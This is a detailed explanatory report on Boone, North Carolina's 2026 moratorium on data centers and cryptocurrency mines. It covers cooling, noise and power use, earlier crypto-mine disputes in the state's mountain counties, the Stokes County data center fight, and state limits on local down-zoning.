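# Boone, North Carolina's one-year moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining

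## Boone, data centers and who decides what gets built

On March 23, 2026, the town council of Boone, a college town in the Blue Ridge Mountains of North Carolina, voted 5-0 to stop accepting applications for data centers and cryptocurrency mines for up to a year, according to WataugaOnline's *Boone Town Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium 5-0* (2026). Nearly 100 residents filled the meeting in support. The moratorium, or temporary halt, ends early if the council adopts permanent rules.

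No one was known to have applied to build a data center in Boone. Mayor Dalton George, who brought the idea of a moratorium to the council, said in WHQR's *Boone approves data center development moratorium* (2026) that the town was "trying to get ahead of it." Laissle (2026), in *Boone to weigh temporary ban on data centers*, reported that proposals elsewhere in the state, in Stokes and Forsyth counties around Winston-Salem, had met local opposition, and that residents and environmental groups had sued over the Stokes plan earlier in March.

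### The town

Boone is the seat of Watauga County, in the northwestern corner of North Carolina. The 2020 census counted 19,092 residents in about 6.3 square miles. The town is more than 3,200 feet above sea level, and the University of North Carolina System's *Appalachian State University* page lists the campus there at 3,333 feet.

That campus dominates the town. Appalachian State University's *About App State* page lists 21,308 students for fall 2026, more than the town has residents. The two figures overlap, because the census counts students who live in Boone as residents, but the university's figure also includes online students and a second campus in Hickory, a city in the foothills. The Hickory campus opened in 2023 with more than 360 students. WFDD's *Fall enrollment at Appalachian State is highest in school history* (2023) noted that land for expansion in Boone was scarce at the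 time, a shortage that a data center developer would also face.

Tourism is the other large part of the local economy. Visit North Carolina's *Visitor Spending by County* (2026) estimates that visitors spent $531.8 million in Watauga County in 2025 and supported 2,984 jobs. That is 1.4% of all visitor spending in the state. The county has about 54,800 people, and Carolina Demography's *U.S. Census Bureau 2025 City and Town Population Estimates* (2026) puts the state's population at 11.2 million, so Watauga's visitor spending per resident is nearly three times the state average. Visitor spending grew 3.1% in the county, compared with 1.3% statewide. These figures cover the whole county, including the resort town of Blowing Rock, so Boone's share is smaller.

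Boone's town government is small. The budget the council was due to adopt in June 2026 came to about $48 million, including $29.8 million for the general fund, which pays for ordinary services such as police. WataugaOnline's *Boone Town Council* (2026) gives the proposed property tax rate as 44 cents per $100 of value, on about $2.47 billion of property. That would raise roughly $10.9 million if every owner paid in full. One very expensive industrial building would noticeably increase a tax base of that size.

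A mayor and five council members govern Boone, and a hired manager runs the staff. The council members in early 2026 were Todd Carter, Virginia Roseman, Eric Plaag, Adrian Tait and Anne Pruitt. Jane Shook is the planning director, and Allison Meade is the town attorney. A separate Planning Commission reviews proposed changes to the building rules and sends its comments to the council before the council votes.

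### What happens inside a data center

Charlotte, the state's largest city, adopted its own moratorium in June 2026. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) page defines a data center as a facility that houses computers and related equipment for processing, storing and managing digital data. This covers everything from an IT closet in an office building to a "hyperscale" facility, the industry's word for the enormous sites that serve the largest cloud and AI companies. Any town that wants to regulate data centers therefore has to decide how large a facility must be before its rules apply.

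A data center houses computers in rows of tall metal racks. The utility delivers electricity at high voltage, and transformers step it down for the computers. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start. Nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, so a data center whose computers draw one megawatt (MW, a rate of electricity use) has to get rid of about one megawatt of heat for as long as they run. That is roughly the heat from 670 household space heaters on their highest setting.

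Ordinary data centers remove heat by using fans to push cool air through the racks. A conventional rack might draw 10 kilowatts, but a rack full of AI chips can draw more than 100 and produce more heat than air can easily remove. Operators of AI racks usually pump liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips.

The heat still has to leave the building, and the cooling method determines how much water a site consumes. In evaporative cooling, warm water runs down through a tower while fans blow air across it. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the operator has to replace it. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, and a megawatt is a million joules per second, so removing one megawatt of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 0.42 kilograms of water per second, or roughly 9,500 gallons a day. Real towers use some extra water to flush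 out minerals that would otherwise build up, and in cold weather less water evaporates because the air removes more of the heat directly.

Closed-loop cooling circulates the same liquid between the computers and an outdoor unit that works like a very large car radiator. After the first filling, it needs little new water. It uses more electricity than evaporative cooling because fans, and often refrigeration compressors, have to do the cooling that evaporation would have done. The liquid commonly contains antifreeze and corrosion inhibitors, and the operator eventually has to dispose of it.

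A data center with a "closed-loop" cooling system can still consume water. In many buildings, the closed loop carries heat from the computers to a tower outside, which releases it by evaporating water. When a developer promises a closed-loop system, the town still needs to know how the heat gets into the air.

### How a cryptocurrency mine differs

A cryptocurrency mine is also a collection of computers that turns electricity into heat, but its computers do only one job. In Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, each machine takes a batch of recent transactions, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a fixed formula whose output is unpredictable. If the output is below a target value, the machine's owner wins a payment in new coins. If not, the machine changes the number and tries again, trillions of times a second. The software adjusts the target so that someone wins about every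 ten minutes, however many machines are running. Adding machines therefore gives their owner a larger share of the guesses but doesn't produce more coins overall, so miners run as many as they can afford to power, day and night.

That business needs little besides cheap electricity. A lost hour costs the miner some income but harms no customer, so a mine can do without backup generators or much of a building. Many operators put the machines in shipping containers or open-sided metal sheds, draw outside air in on one side and blow it out hot on the other. A typical machine draws three or four kilowatts, so one megawatt powers roughly 250 to 300 of them. Each has its own small, fast fans, about as loud up close as a vacuum cleaner. With only a thin wall or none between them and the neighbors, the fans can produce a steady whine at all hours.

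Data centers make noise too, mostly from cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building and from generators during tests. But the computers sit behind solid walls, and the owner of an expensive permanent building has the money and a reason to install quieter equipment. Data centers therefore tend to be quieter than cryptocurrency mines, though the noise at any site depends heavily on its design.

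Cryptocurrency mines are much easier to move than data centers. After China banned mining in 2021, operators shipped machines abroad and had many of them running within months. A data center's owner has spent far more on the building, power equipment and fiber-optic connections, and its customers expect it to stay where it is. Neither kind of facility employs many people for the electricity it uses, but a mine needs fewer, and a handful of technicians can keep one running. A large data center needs security guards, electricians, cooling engineers and people to replace hardware around the clock, which can mean a few dozen to a few hundred jobs.

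The owner of a cryptocurrency mine can convert it into a site for AI computing. The owner keeps the land and, most importantly, the connection to the electric grid, which a new project may wait years to get. The mining machines must be replaced with AI servers because their chips can only run the mining formula. The owner also puts up a suitable building or rebuilds the old one, and adds liquid cooling, backup power and faster fiber. Core Scientific, a large Bitcoin mining company, agreed in June 2024 to convert about 200 megawatts of its capacity in this way for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing.

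Conversion poses a problem for any local rule that treats cryptocurrency mines and data centers separately. Waynesville, another town in the North Carolina mountains, bans cryptocurrency mining but allows traditional data centers in certain industrial districts, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*. Under such rules, whether a project is allowed depends heavily on what counts as "traditional." Boone's staff instead drafted a single moratorium covering mines, data processing facilities, data centers and "similar" uses.

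### How big is big

When Watauga County took up the subject of data centers in April 2026, its staff classified them by electricity use. They defined a small data center as one that draws 1 to 10 MW, as much as 700 to 7,000 homes, and a mid-size one as one that draws 10 to 100 MW. WataugaOnline's *WATAUGA COUNTY COMMISSIONERS MEET TUESDAY* (2026), drawing on the staff's material, compares the mid-size range to the demand of a rural electric cooperative's entire service area.

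The staff's ratio of 700 homes per megawatt is reasonable. It implies about 12,500 kilowatt-hours per home per year, close to what a North Carolina household uses. That is an average, though, and homes draw far more on a freezing January morning, while a data center's demand stays fairly level. At the same ratio, a site at the top of the mid-size class would use as much electricity as 70,000 homes, and Watauga County has fewer than 70,000 people.

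AI campuses have grown much larger than these size classes. In March 2025 the developer Crusoe announced it would expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to eight buildings and 1,200 MW. That is twelve times the top of the county's mid-size range and, by the county's arithmetic, as much power as 840,000 homes use.

Such a project would be hard to fit inside Boone. The largest data center projects can spread over hundreds of acres, according to *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a notice from the City of Mattoon, Illinois. Boone covers only about 4,050 acres, much of it steep or already occupied, so a 400-acre campus would take up about a tenth of the town. A small data center or a container mine, however, could fit on an ordinary industrial lot. The surrounding county has more room, and its staff warned that cool temperatures, available land and regional fiber lines made it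 more attractive to developers than many rural mountain counties realize.

### How a North Carolina town controls building

A town in North Carolina has only the powers over land that the state legislature, the General Assembly, has given it. The main one is zoning. The town draws a map that divides its land into districts for uses such as houses, shops or industry, and a written code lists what is permitted in each district. Boone keeps these and its other building-site rules in a single code, the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO).

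If the code permits a use "by right," a developer who meets the written requirements is entitled to a permit, even if the neighbors object or the council dislikes the project. Other uses need a special use permit, which a local board grants or denies after a hearing on the evidence. If a district's list leaves a use out, nobody may build it there. New kinds of business are hard to fit into this system because the lists predate them. Boone's UDO did not mention data centers in early 2026, and Meade told the council that they counted as manufacturing, which the code allowed in the M-1 industrial district.

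The code can also attach standards to a use, such as a minimum distance from the property line, a noise limit or a screen of trees. Boone's standards for general manufacturing, for example, cover visible emissions, odors, electrical disturbance, noise and dust. When a use is allowed by right, the standards are most of the control a town has. Even if the town doesn't ban the use, a demanding standard can make a project quieter or more expensive, or lead a developer to look for a site elsewhere.

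A council can change its rules by redrawing the zoning map or by changing the wording of the code, which is called a text amendment. In Boone, staff draft the text amendment, the town advertises and holds a public hearing before the Planning Commission and the council, the commission sends the council its comments, and the council votes. State law limits what an amendment may do, especially if it is a down-zoning, which leaves landowners with fewer permitted uses than they had.

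All of this takes months, and in the meantime a developer can apply under the old rules. If a town in North Carolina changes its rules while an application is pending, the developer may pick which version applies, which lawyers call permit choice. Speeding up the new rules after an application arrives therefore has little effect on that project.

During a moratorium, the town accepts no applications of the kind it names, so nobody can lock in the old rules while the staff write new ones. State law sets conditions, which Boone's planners summarized in the hearing packet, the Town of Boone's *Town Council Special Meeting* (2026). A moratorium must last no longer than the underlying problem reasonably requires, and a town may not impose one to gain time for writing rules about housing. A moratorium also does not apply retroactively. In Charlotte, which chose 150 days compared with Boone's maximum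 of twelve months, developers with approved projects or complete applications could continue building, and existing data centers kept running.

A town's zoning authority is also limited to the land inside its borders and, where the state permits, a belt of land just outside them known as its extraterritorial jurisdiction. Beyond that, the county decides what can be built. Watauga County regulates disruptive uses such as heavy industry through a High Impact Land Use ordinance, which in April 2026 did not define data centers or set any rules for them.

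## Before Boone: crypto mines and the first pauses in the North Carolina mountains, 2021 to February 2026

Cherokee County is at the far western tip of North Carolina, about 150 miles southwest of Boone. It has no zoning except in its two towns, Murphy and Andrews, and on the land of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. This allowed a company with a building permit to put a cryptocurrency mine in a field next to someone's house in 2021. The noise made Murphy notorious across the mountains, and other local governments began writing rules to keep mines out.

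### The mines at Marble and Murphy

The county's first mine caused little trouble. Core Scientific acquired a former thread factory in Marble, east of Murphy, in 2017 and was mining there by 2018, with the machines indoors. In 2023, a company executive told the Cherokee Scout, the local newspaper, that Core Scientific had invested more than $65 million in the site and employed more than 30 people there full time. Ben Adams, a county commissioner, put the number of jobs at 10 to 15 a few months later, in WFAE's *In Murphy, North Carolina's western-most town, cryptomining noise prompts new regulations* (2024). Both figures are a small fraction of the hundreds of jobs the county lost when the thread factory closed in 2015.

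The trouble started with a cryptocurrency mine on Harshaw Road, outside Murphy. In July 2021 a San Francisco company called Exponential Digital paid $450,000 for three acres in a cornfield and set up five shipping containers full of computers and fans, the Cherokee Scout reported. By 2023 the mine was operating as PrimeBlock. A neighbor, Jennifer Lugiewicz, told the county commissioners in October 2021 that the noise outside her front door was about 65 decibels, a little louder than conversation. At a meeting that December, another resident reported 50 to 55 decibels about three-quarters of a mile away.

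Weir's January 2023 CNN story, *How the blare of a crypto mine woke up this Blue Ridge*, reported readings of 55 to 85 decibels in the Lugiewicz yard, depending on the weather. That range is very wide, since each 10-decibel increase means ten times the sound power and sounds roughly twice as loud. Federal health researchers recommend hearing protection for a full working day at 85 decibels. The figures come from neighbors' yards, not from an acoustic survey of the area, so they give only a rough idea of how loud the mine was. The neighbors' main complaint was that the noise never stopped. They could also hear a racetrack three miles away, but didn't mind because the racing stopped at night.

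Legally blind residents told the commissioners that the hum interfered with the hearing they relied on for daily tasks. Neighbors told Weir that the mine kept running during the rolling blackouts of Christmas 2022, while their own power went off every hour. PrimeBlock's co-owner had promised sound walls and quieter cooling, but the company stopped after building walls on two sides.

In November 2021 the county manager said there was already effectively a moratorium on new mines because the area had no spare power for them, according to the Cherokee Scout. But two years later the county had at least three mines, including a second open-air one, in the community of Ranger.

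### How Cherokee County's moratorium lapsed

The commissioners first tried to regulate the noise. The county attorney, Darryl Brown, told residents in December 2021 that no state law let a county block a particular type of business. His draft ordinance instead limited any sound lasting an hour or more to 50 decibels, measured anywhere off the property it came from. The resident's reading put the Harshaw Road mine at or over that limit from three-quarters of a mile away. A first offense would have carried a fine of at most $50, the Cherokee Scout reported, while PrimeBlock said it took in $24.4 million in the last quarter of 2021. A repeat offense would have been a misdemeanor.

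The draft exempted gunfire and daytime farm machinery, but many residents still thought it threatened noisy activities they enjoyed. Accounts differ on what happened next, though the mine kept running. Weir wrote that the county had newly passed a law against continuous noise and that Brown was looking for a way to enforce it. A year later, Adams said the public had rejected a noise ordinance at a hearing.

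Anger over the mine helped change the county board in the 2022 election, when Adams campaigned against crypto mining. The new board asked Congress to ban or regulate the mines, then considered land-use rules, which most commissioners would accept only if they weren't called zoning. The county had to set up a planning board and adopt a comprehensive plan before it could impose a moratorium. On October 2, 2023, two years after the Harshaw Road mine started up, the commissioners voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on "high-impact" facilities, which also included nuclear waste dumps and private prisons. It barred new mines and the expansion of existing ones, but did not reduce the noise from mines already running. Core Scientific called the moratorium vague and overbroad.

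Cherokee County's moratorium also did not mention AI. In August 2024 the Cherokee Scout reported that Core Scientific seemed to be replacing the mining machines at its 104 MW Marble site with equipment for AI. The county manager, Randy Wiggins, found nothing in the moratorium that applied. A permit application would have triggered a county review, but the building office said it had issued no new permits. That month the town of Murphy, which unlike the county has zoning, permanently banned crypto mines inside its limits, but the ban did not mention AI either.

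The planning board never produced a permanent ordinance, and the moratorium expired. Two commissioners, Dan Eichenbaum and Cal Stiles, explained why at a candidates' forum in February 2026. Brown had advised against a legal fight with billion-dollar companies, and Eichenbaum gave the example of spending $600 to collect a $100 fine. Stiles added, according to the Cherokee Scout, that an executive order from President Trump favoring the AI industry would probably override a local ordinance. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself invalidate a county's rules, although it could make a federal lawsuit more likely, and a small county has good reason to fear the cost.

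In January 2026, Adams asked the board to renew the moratorium and add AI data centers to it, but the board did nothing. Adams tried again in February, by reviving the dormant planning board. "You only get one shot," Brown told the commissioners, according to the Cherokee Scout. Brown said they could adopt a new permanent ordinance but not a new moratorium.

Meanwhile the Marble site became a large AI data center. In its directory entry *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the site has 65 MW of computing equipment, all held by CoreWeave by May 2026, and that it cost $2.5 billion. At 700 homes per megawatt, 65 MW equals the demand of about 45,500 homes. The county has fewer than 30,000 people.

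WHQR's *Cherokee County residents were upset about crypto mines* (2026) reported that Core Scientific's plan for its Marble site included more than 170 diesel generators. Three wells on the site supply most of its water. The town of Andrews refused to take the wastewater because the company had no environmental plan, so the site will need its own septic tanks. The county received $268,000 in taxes from the site in 2024, its last full year as a crypto mine, and has hired a contractor to value the new equipment. Other sites may change in the same way, since Core Scientific told investors it was converting most of its facilities to AI work.

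### What the neighboring counties and towns wrote

In 2022, commissioners in Clay County, which borders Cherokee County, paused crypto mining to study its noise, its environmental effects and whether local infrastructure could support it, according to the Clay County Progress article *Crypto mining put on hold in Clay County*. They banned commercial mines by the end of that August.

In 2023 the idea spread east. Mountain Xpress' *Buncombe sets hearing to block crypto mines* says complaints from Cherokee County inspired officials in Buncombe County, which surrounds Asheville, the largest city in the mountains. In Waynesville, west of Asheville, town planners put CNN's story about Murphy first on a list of background reading for their board.

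Buncombe took the longest. It began a one-year moratorium on crypto mining in May 2023, extended it for a year, and approved permanent rules on November 19, 2024, according to Mountain Xpress' *County commissioners approve expanded emergency housing*. The text staff proposed to the board, Buncombe County's *Permitted Uses Text Amendments* (2024), prohibits crypto mining in every district and allows data centers of 5,000 square feet or more in four. Those data centers must operate entirely inside a building and keep cooling equipment and generators at least 100 feet from homes and residential lots. They may not test generators between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m.

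Buncombe's noise rule caps sound at the property line at 55 decibels. The developer must also measure the sound level on the land before building, and the finished data center may not be louder than that. On a quiet rural site, where the level at night can be below 40 decibels, this second limit could be much stricter than the cap. The rules do not limit water use. The county is not a water provider and told Mountain Xpress it had no legal authority to set such limits.

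Henderson County, just south of Buncombe, needed only 58 days. Its commissioners imposed a 60-day moratorium on May 1, 2023 and adopted standards on June 28. These appear in full in Henderson County's *Request for Board Action* (2026):

- A mine may not be built within two miles of an existing home on another property, a residential district, a school, a park or a place of worship.
- It may not operate between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., or at any time on Sunday.
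- Its noise may not exceed 50 decibels, measured within 100 feet of its perimeter.
- It needs a sound wall at least eight feet high, and it may not be visible from a state-designated scenic byway.

These rules regulate crypto mines so tightly that they come close to a ban. A developer would have to find a circle in Henderson County with a two-mile radius, an area of more than 12 square miles, that contains no houses. The mine could then run for only 90 of the 168 hours in a week, although the business depends on running all the time. In July 2026 the county's planning staff asked the commissioners to apply the same standards to data centers of 4,000 square feet or more. The limit on hours would be even harder on a data center, because its customers expect it to be available at night.

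Madison County, north of Asheville, paused data processing facilities, including crypto mines, for a year in June 2023. Its commissioners unanimously approved rules for them in May 2024, just before the year ran out, according to *Cryptocurrency, Data Centers, Government Protective Services* (2024), a staff memo from neighboring Buncombe County. The rules allow facilities under 10,000 square feet in commercial districts and larger ones in industrial districts. They limit height to 35 feet and require security fencing and screening all the way around. These are the mildest of the new county rules, and they would let a developer build something. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of moratoria, found no ordinance replacing the pause and suggested that the pause may have lapsed.

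On January 8, 2024, McDowell County, between Asheville and Boone, ended its moratorium by prohibiting new crypto mines, though residents may still mine at home. The county later adopted a separate six-month moratorium on data centers. The county manager said the county could not ban data centers because the law already allows them, according to The McDowell News' *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium*.

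Waynesville and surrounding Haywood County wrote rules before any large mine had arrived. In September 2023 the Town of Waynesville (2023) scheduled a hearing on a text amendment to prohibit both crypto mines and data centers. In the end, the town banned only the mines and restricted data centers to certain industrial districts. Smoky Mountain News reported that Haywood County put limits on water use, energy demand and site impacts into its high-impact development ordinance and required facilities to be at least 750 feet from neighboring property lines.

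A 750-foot setback would do little to quiet a mine like the one on Harshaw Road. In the open, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A mine that produces 50 to 55 decibels at three-quarters of a mile would produce roughly 65 to 70 at 750 feet, about what Lugiewicz reported at her front door. At Henderson's two miles, it would produce levels in the low to mid 40s. Hills, trees and wind change these numbers considerably, but a setback alone must be very large to make an open-air mine quiet. Requiring a building, as Buncombe does for data centers, addresses the noise at its source.

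Towns were still adding crypto rules in 2025. Hildebran, in the foothills southeast of Boone, passed a 55-decibel limit and a ban on overnight operation after learning that Digihost, a Canadian mining company, had bought land inside the town. By then nine mountain counties had some kind of ban or protective ordinance, according to Carolina Public Press, though its count includes Cherokee County, where the moratorium had already expired.

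### Clay County and Canton turn to data centers

Over the winter of 2025-26, local governments in the mountains turned their attention from crypto mines to data centers. On January 8, 2026, Clay County added a ban on commercial data centers to its ban on mines. The new ban has no end date and covers facilities with a peak demand of 2 MW or more, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*. That threshold is low, equal to the demand of about 1,400 homes, and would prohibit most of what Watauga County's staff call a small data center.

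It is unclear whether Clay's ban would hold up in court. If McDowell's manager and Brown are right about the limits of county power, a developer could challenge it, but Adams cited Clay as proof that a county could keep these facilities out without adopting zoning. A ban that nobody has challenged can still discourage developers, since most would rather look elsewhere than spend a year in court to build in a small mountain county.

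The paper mill in Canton, a town in Haywood County, closed in 2023, which cost the area more than 1,000 jobs and left a 185-acre industrial site. Out-of-town companies asked about using the site for data centers, though none had concrete plans. In response, the Board of Aldermen voted unanimously on February 11, 2026, to stop accepting and processing applications for data centers, server farms and crypto mines for twelve months.

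WHQR's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* describes a crowd of at least a hundred, with dozens listening to a loudspeaker outside in the cold. Tabbitha Ross, a farmer, recalled that the mill's water use had interrupted the town's supply and asked how a data center would find enough water. Anthony Rickman, a former mill worker, wanted light industry that would employ people. Mayor Zeb Smathers said Canton would get only a few chances to decide what came after the mill, and that the town would spend the year researching ordinances to limit data centers. Boone's mayor, Dalton George, cited Canton as a model for Boone.

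### Project Delta in Stokes County

The largest fight of that winter was outside the mountains, in Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem. The developer Engineered Land Solutions wanted to build a hyperscale data center campus, Project Delta, near the small town of Walnut Cove. The site covers 1,848 acres, nearly half the area of Boone. Inside Climate News reported in *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning* that the land includes or borders farms, homes and the burial grounds of Native American and enslaved people.

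The county commissioners approved the rezoning on January 12, 2026, while hundreds of people who could not fit in the room booed outside. They also changed the rules to allow similar projects elsewhere in the county. Commissioner Sonya Cox defended the vote as a sacrifice the county had to make for revenue, and said residents wanted a new hospital and more than four deputies on the roads at a time. The developers said the project could bring in $20 million to $40 million in taxes, WFAE (2026) reported.

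Community groups and residents sued on March 12, eleven days before Boone's vote. The county voided both decisions about a month later, according to *What is going on with data centers in Stokes County, North Carolina?* by the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, which represented the plaintiffs. It did so because it had not notified residents by the legal deadline, as County Manager Jeff Sanborn admitted in WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026). The developer would have to reapply, but the reversal did not prevent the commissioners from approving the project again.

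A moratorium could have filled that gap. The county's planning board recommended a six-month one (Laissle, 2026, *Stokes planning board backs pause on data center development*), and many speakers supported it at a packed meeting on July 13. The commissioners voted it down, according to WHQR's *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* (2026). The Southern Coalition for Social Justice also criticized proposed amendments to the county's rules that would open the way for data centers, because they lacked setbacks, limits on water use and adequate noise limits. Stokes drew crowds at least as large as Canton's, but the Stokes commissioners wanted the project.

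### How often a pause became a rule

At least six mountain counties paused crypto mining in 2022 and 2023, and five of them replaced the pause with permanent rules. Henderson did so in two months, Madison in eleven, and Buncombe in a year and a half. Cherokee, which had the worst problem, did not. It had no zoning code to amend, so it had to create a planning board and a comprehensive plan before it could start on permanent rules, and the companies it was trying to regulate were already there and had lawyers. Boone's position in early 2026 was much closer to Buncombe's, with a zoning code, a planning staff and no known applicant.

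The five successes are weaker evidence for data centers than for crypto mines. A mine brings a county noise and only a few jobs, so commissioners give up very little by banning one. A data center may bring millions of dollars in taxes, and the Stokes vote suggests that revenue can change a board's mind. Several of the crypto rules also became outdated within about three years. Clay and McDowell had to act again on data centers, and Henderson's staff asked for broader standards. The pauses Canton and Boone adopted in 2026 covered both kinds of facility, but neither town had yet decided what its permanent rules would allow.

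## February 2026: the mayor's request and the gap in the zoning code

On February 25, 2026, two weeks after Canton's vote, Mayor Dalton George asked the Boone council to discuss a moratorium of its own. That date comes from the minutes, which the Town of Boone reprinted in its packet for the March 23 hearing. Watauga Online's *Boone Town Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) dates the discussion to March 11, but by then the town was already advertising the hearing in the newspaper.

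Members of the public spoke first. One resident worried about the load on infrastructure still affected by Hurricane Helene, which flooded the North Carolina mountains in September 2024, and said a data center could strain limited water supplies and displace people. A speaker from the environmental group MountainTrue also supported a moratorium. The minutes list no speakers in favor of data centers. Canton's council had heard from one supporter, a union electrician who works at a Facebook data center in Forest City and wanted one built in Canton, according to Smoky Mountain News' *A hard no to high tech*.

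George told the council that the intent was to be proactive. George later explained the timing in The Appalachian's *Town moratorium prevents construction of data centers in Boone for a year*, saying that many communities were having this conversation when data centers were already going up and residents were already feeling the effects.

### MountainTrue and the council's questions

George then invited Andy Hill of MountainTrue to speak. MountainTrue is an Asheville nonprofit that works to protect forests and rivers across the southern Blue Ridge, and its Watauga Riverkeeper program monitors rivers around Boone. The group had already backed Canton's moratorium in a joint letter with the Southern Environmental Law Center. Hill told the council that data centers bring no direct benefit to the local community, and he offered the group's help in evaluating their impacts and writing regulations.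 MountainTrue was also an advocate on the issue, and before the March hearing its *Take Action* (2026) urged residents to say "no" to new data centers in Boone.

Council member Eric Plaag was astonished by how much farmland elsewhere had gone to other uses in recent years, and was concerned about water. Plaag said some data centers use coolant instead of water, and asked how operators dispose of used coolant. Hill replied that chemical cooling made neither financial nor environmental sense, because operators often mix the chemicals with water and can pollute groundwater and eventually streams. Hill said data centers can also discharge superheated water, which could harm aquatic life, fishing, tourism and the local brewing industry. Hill thought Boone's economy was strong and varied enough for the town to put its natural resources first.

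Hill's answer was mostly about leaks and discharges and did not resolve Plaag's question about disposal. The town's planners listed the storage and disposal of liquid coolants among their concerns for the March hearing.

Virginia Roseman, another council member, asked whether Boone's moratorium could last longer than Canton's twelve months. George replied that the mayor would support a one-year moratorium, and the minutes record no legal answer. State law sets no maximum length, but a longer moratorium would have been harder to justify.

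Planning Director Jane Shook and Town Attorney Allison Meade then explained what the existing code allowed and how far the council could change it. Plaag moved that staff research and prepare a one-year moratorium, with a hearing tentatively set for March 23, and develop standards for data centers. Roseman seconded, and the council agreed unanimously. Before the discussion ended, Anne Pruitt asked whether anyone had talked to Watauga County. George said the county shared the council's concerns, had been looking into related infrastructure issues, and would probably follow if Boone acted.

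### Why a data center counted as manufacturing

Boone's UDO did not define data centers, but Meade considered them manufacturing, which would put them in the code's catch-all category, Use 14.10, "Manufacturing, Other." An owner of M-1 land could therefore have applied to build one under rules not written for data centers.

The planners' report for the March hearing described how poorly those rules fit data centers. Boone created Use 14.10 for plants that assemble, fabricate, finish or package goods, including plants that turn raw materials into other products. The standards for that use deal with nuisances such as odors, noise and dust, so a data center could meet all of them and still use an enormous amount of electricity and water.

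Meade's reading was more cautious than the alternative argument, that a building full of computers manufactures nothing and Boone's code therefore allowed data centers nowhere. North Carolina courts read ambiguous zoning rules in favor of the landowner's free use of the land. The state Supreme Court applied that principle in a 2024 case against the town of Wake Forest, cited in Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), a developer's lawsuit against Chatham County in central North Carolina. If Boone had rejected an application because data centers weren't really manufacturing, it might well have lost in court. The drawback of Meade's reading is that once a code permits a use, state law makes it very hard for a town to take that permission away.

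Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, a local government must answer in writing when a landowner submits a written question about how its rules apply. The answer binds both sides unless a board or court overturns it. Before the law took effect, on October 27, 2025, Eco TIP West asked Chatham County whether it could build a data center by right on its industrial land. The county confirmed in writing within three days that it could, and the company now argues that this gave it a protected right to build.

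The gap in Boone's code was common. *Jackson implements data center moratorium* (Perri, 2026) reports that Jackson County, southwest of Asheville, lacked a clear definition of a data center when it adopted a moratorium in August 2026. Officials elsewhere said their planning rules weren't equipped for modern data centers, according to *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026). The University of North Carolina's School of Government, which trains and advises local officials, advertised a workshop in *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina* (2026) with the line "Eek! Our local ordinance doesn't have any definition or standards for data centers!"

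### What Boone's planners read

Boone's staff turned to "The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence," the October 2025 issue of *Zoning Practice*, a periodical that the American Planning Association publishes for local planners. In the staff's summary, the article groups the physical effects of data centers under electricity, heat, water and cooling, noise, fiber and connectivity, and compatibility with surrounding land uses. Noise is the only one of these that Use 14.10 also covers. (The "electrical disturbance" in Boone's code is a different problem from high electricity demand. Rules of that kind usually deal with interference with a neighbor's equipment.)

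The article advises communities to learn how these facilities work and write better performance standards. A performance standard limits a measurable effect, such as the sound level at the property line, and lets the developer decide how to comply. This approach suited Boone's legal position because Meade had told the council that it could regulate data centers in M-1 but not remove them.

### The down-zoning law

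Meade attributed that limit to legislation from the previous year, but the law, Session Law 2024-57, dates from December 2024. It was a Hurricane Helene relief bill, and Axios' *Helene relief bill also targets the power of cities in North Carolina* (2024) reported that the zoning provision was on its last page. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the bill on November 26, 2024. The General Assembly overrode the veto on December 11, and the provision took effect that day, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Disaster Relief-3/Budget/Various Law Changes* (2024).

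Under the old law, someone who wanted to restrict a neighbor's land needed the neighbor's consent, but a town acting on its own initiative did not. The new law removed the exception for towns and broadened the definition of down-zoning. The text, in North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 6. Development Regulation*, requires the written consent of every affected owner for a zoning amendment that does any of the following:

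- It lowers the density of development allowed on the land.
- It reduces the permitted uses to fewer than the land's "previous usage" allowed.
- It creates a nonconformity outside a residential district, meaning that an existing use, building, lot or site feature no longer meets the rules.

Removing data centers from M-1 would reduce the permitted uses, so Boone would need every M-1 landowner's signature. The law also does not allow a local government to "initiate" such an amendment, which is why Meade said staff could not propose one.

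Supporters of North Carolina's limits on local down-zoning see the law as basic fairness to people who bought land under one set of rules. Carolina Journal's *New NC law protects property rights by limiting local down-zoning* argues that it makes zoning more predictable for homeowners, businesses and developers, and that zoning is an obstacle to affordable housing. The housing argument has little to do with a data center in a manufacturing district. Carolina Journal's *NC's down-zoning ban* argues that the law goes well beyond preventing abuse and harms smaller municipalities most. DeGraaf (2026), in *Twilight Zone?*, would keep the law but suggests an exception like Arizona's, which lets local governments down-zone to restrict heavy industry. Such an exception might have let Boone ban data centers outright, depending on its wording.

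The law is also retroactive by 180 days, voiding down-zonings that local governments adopted after June 14, 2024. Two of the mountain crypto bans fall in that window: Murphy's, from August 2024, and Buncombe County's, from November 2024. If either ban removed a use that the earlier rules allowed, a landowner could argue that it is void.

### Whether strict standards are also down-zoning

Meade told the council that it could still adopt additional standards for data centers. A noise limit, for example, controls only how data centers operate and leaves them on the list of permitted uses. But some standards might not survive a challenge.

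Nine days after the law took effect, Adam Lovelady, a professor at the School of Government, examined what it meant for new land uses, including crypto mining, in *Limits on "Down-Zoning"* (2024). He wrote that ordinances for new uses commonly restrict them and add development standards, and that such changes "likely will be down-zonings." This is considerably less reassuring than Meade's advice, but Lovelady's more detailed analysis still allows for standards that don't reduce density, remove a use or create a nonconformity.

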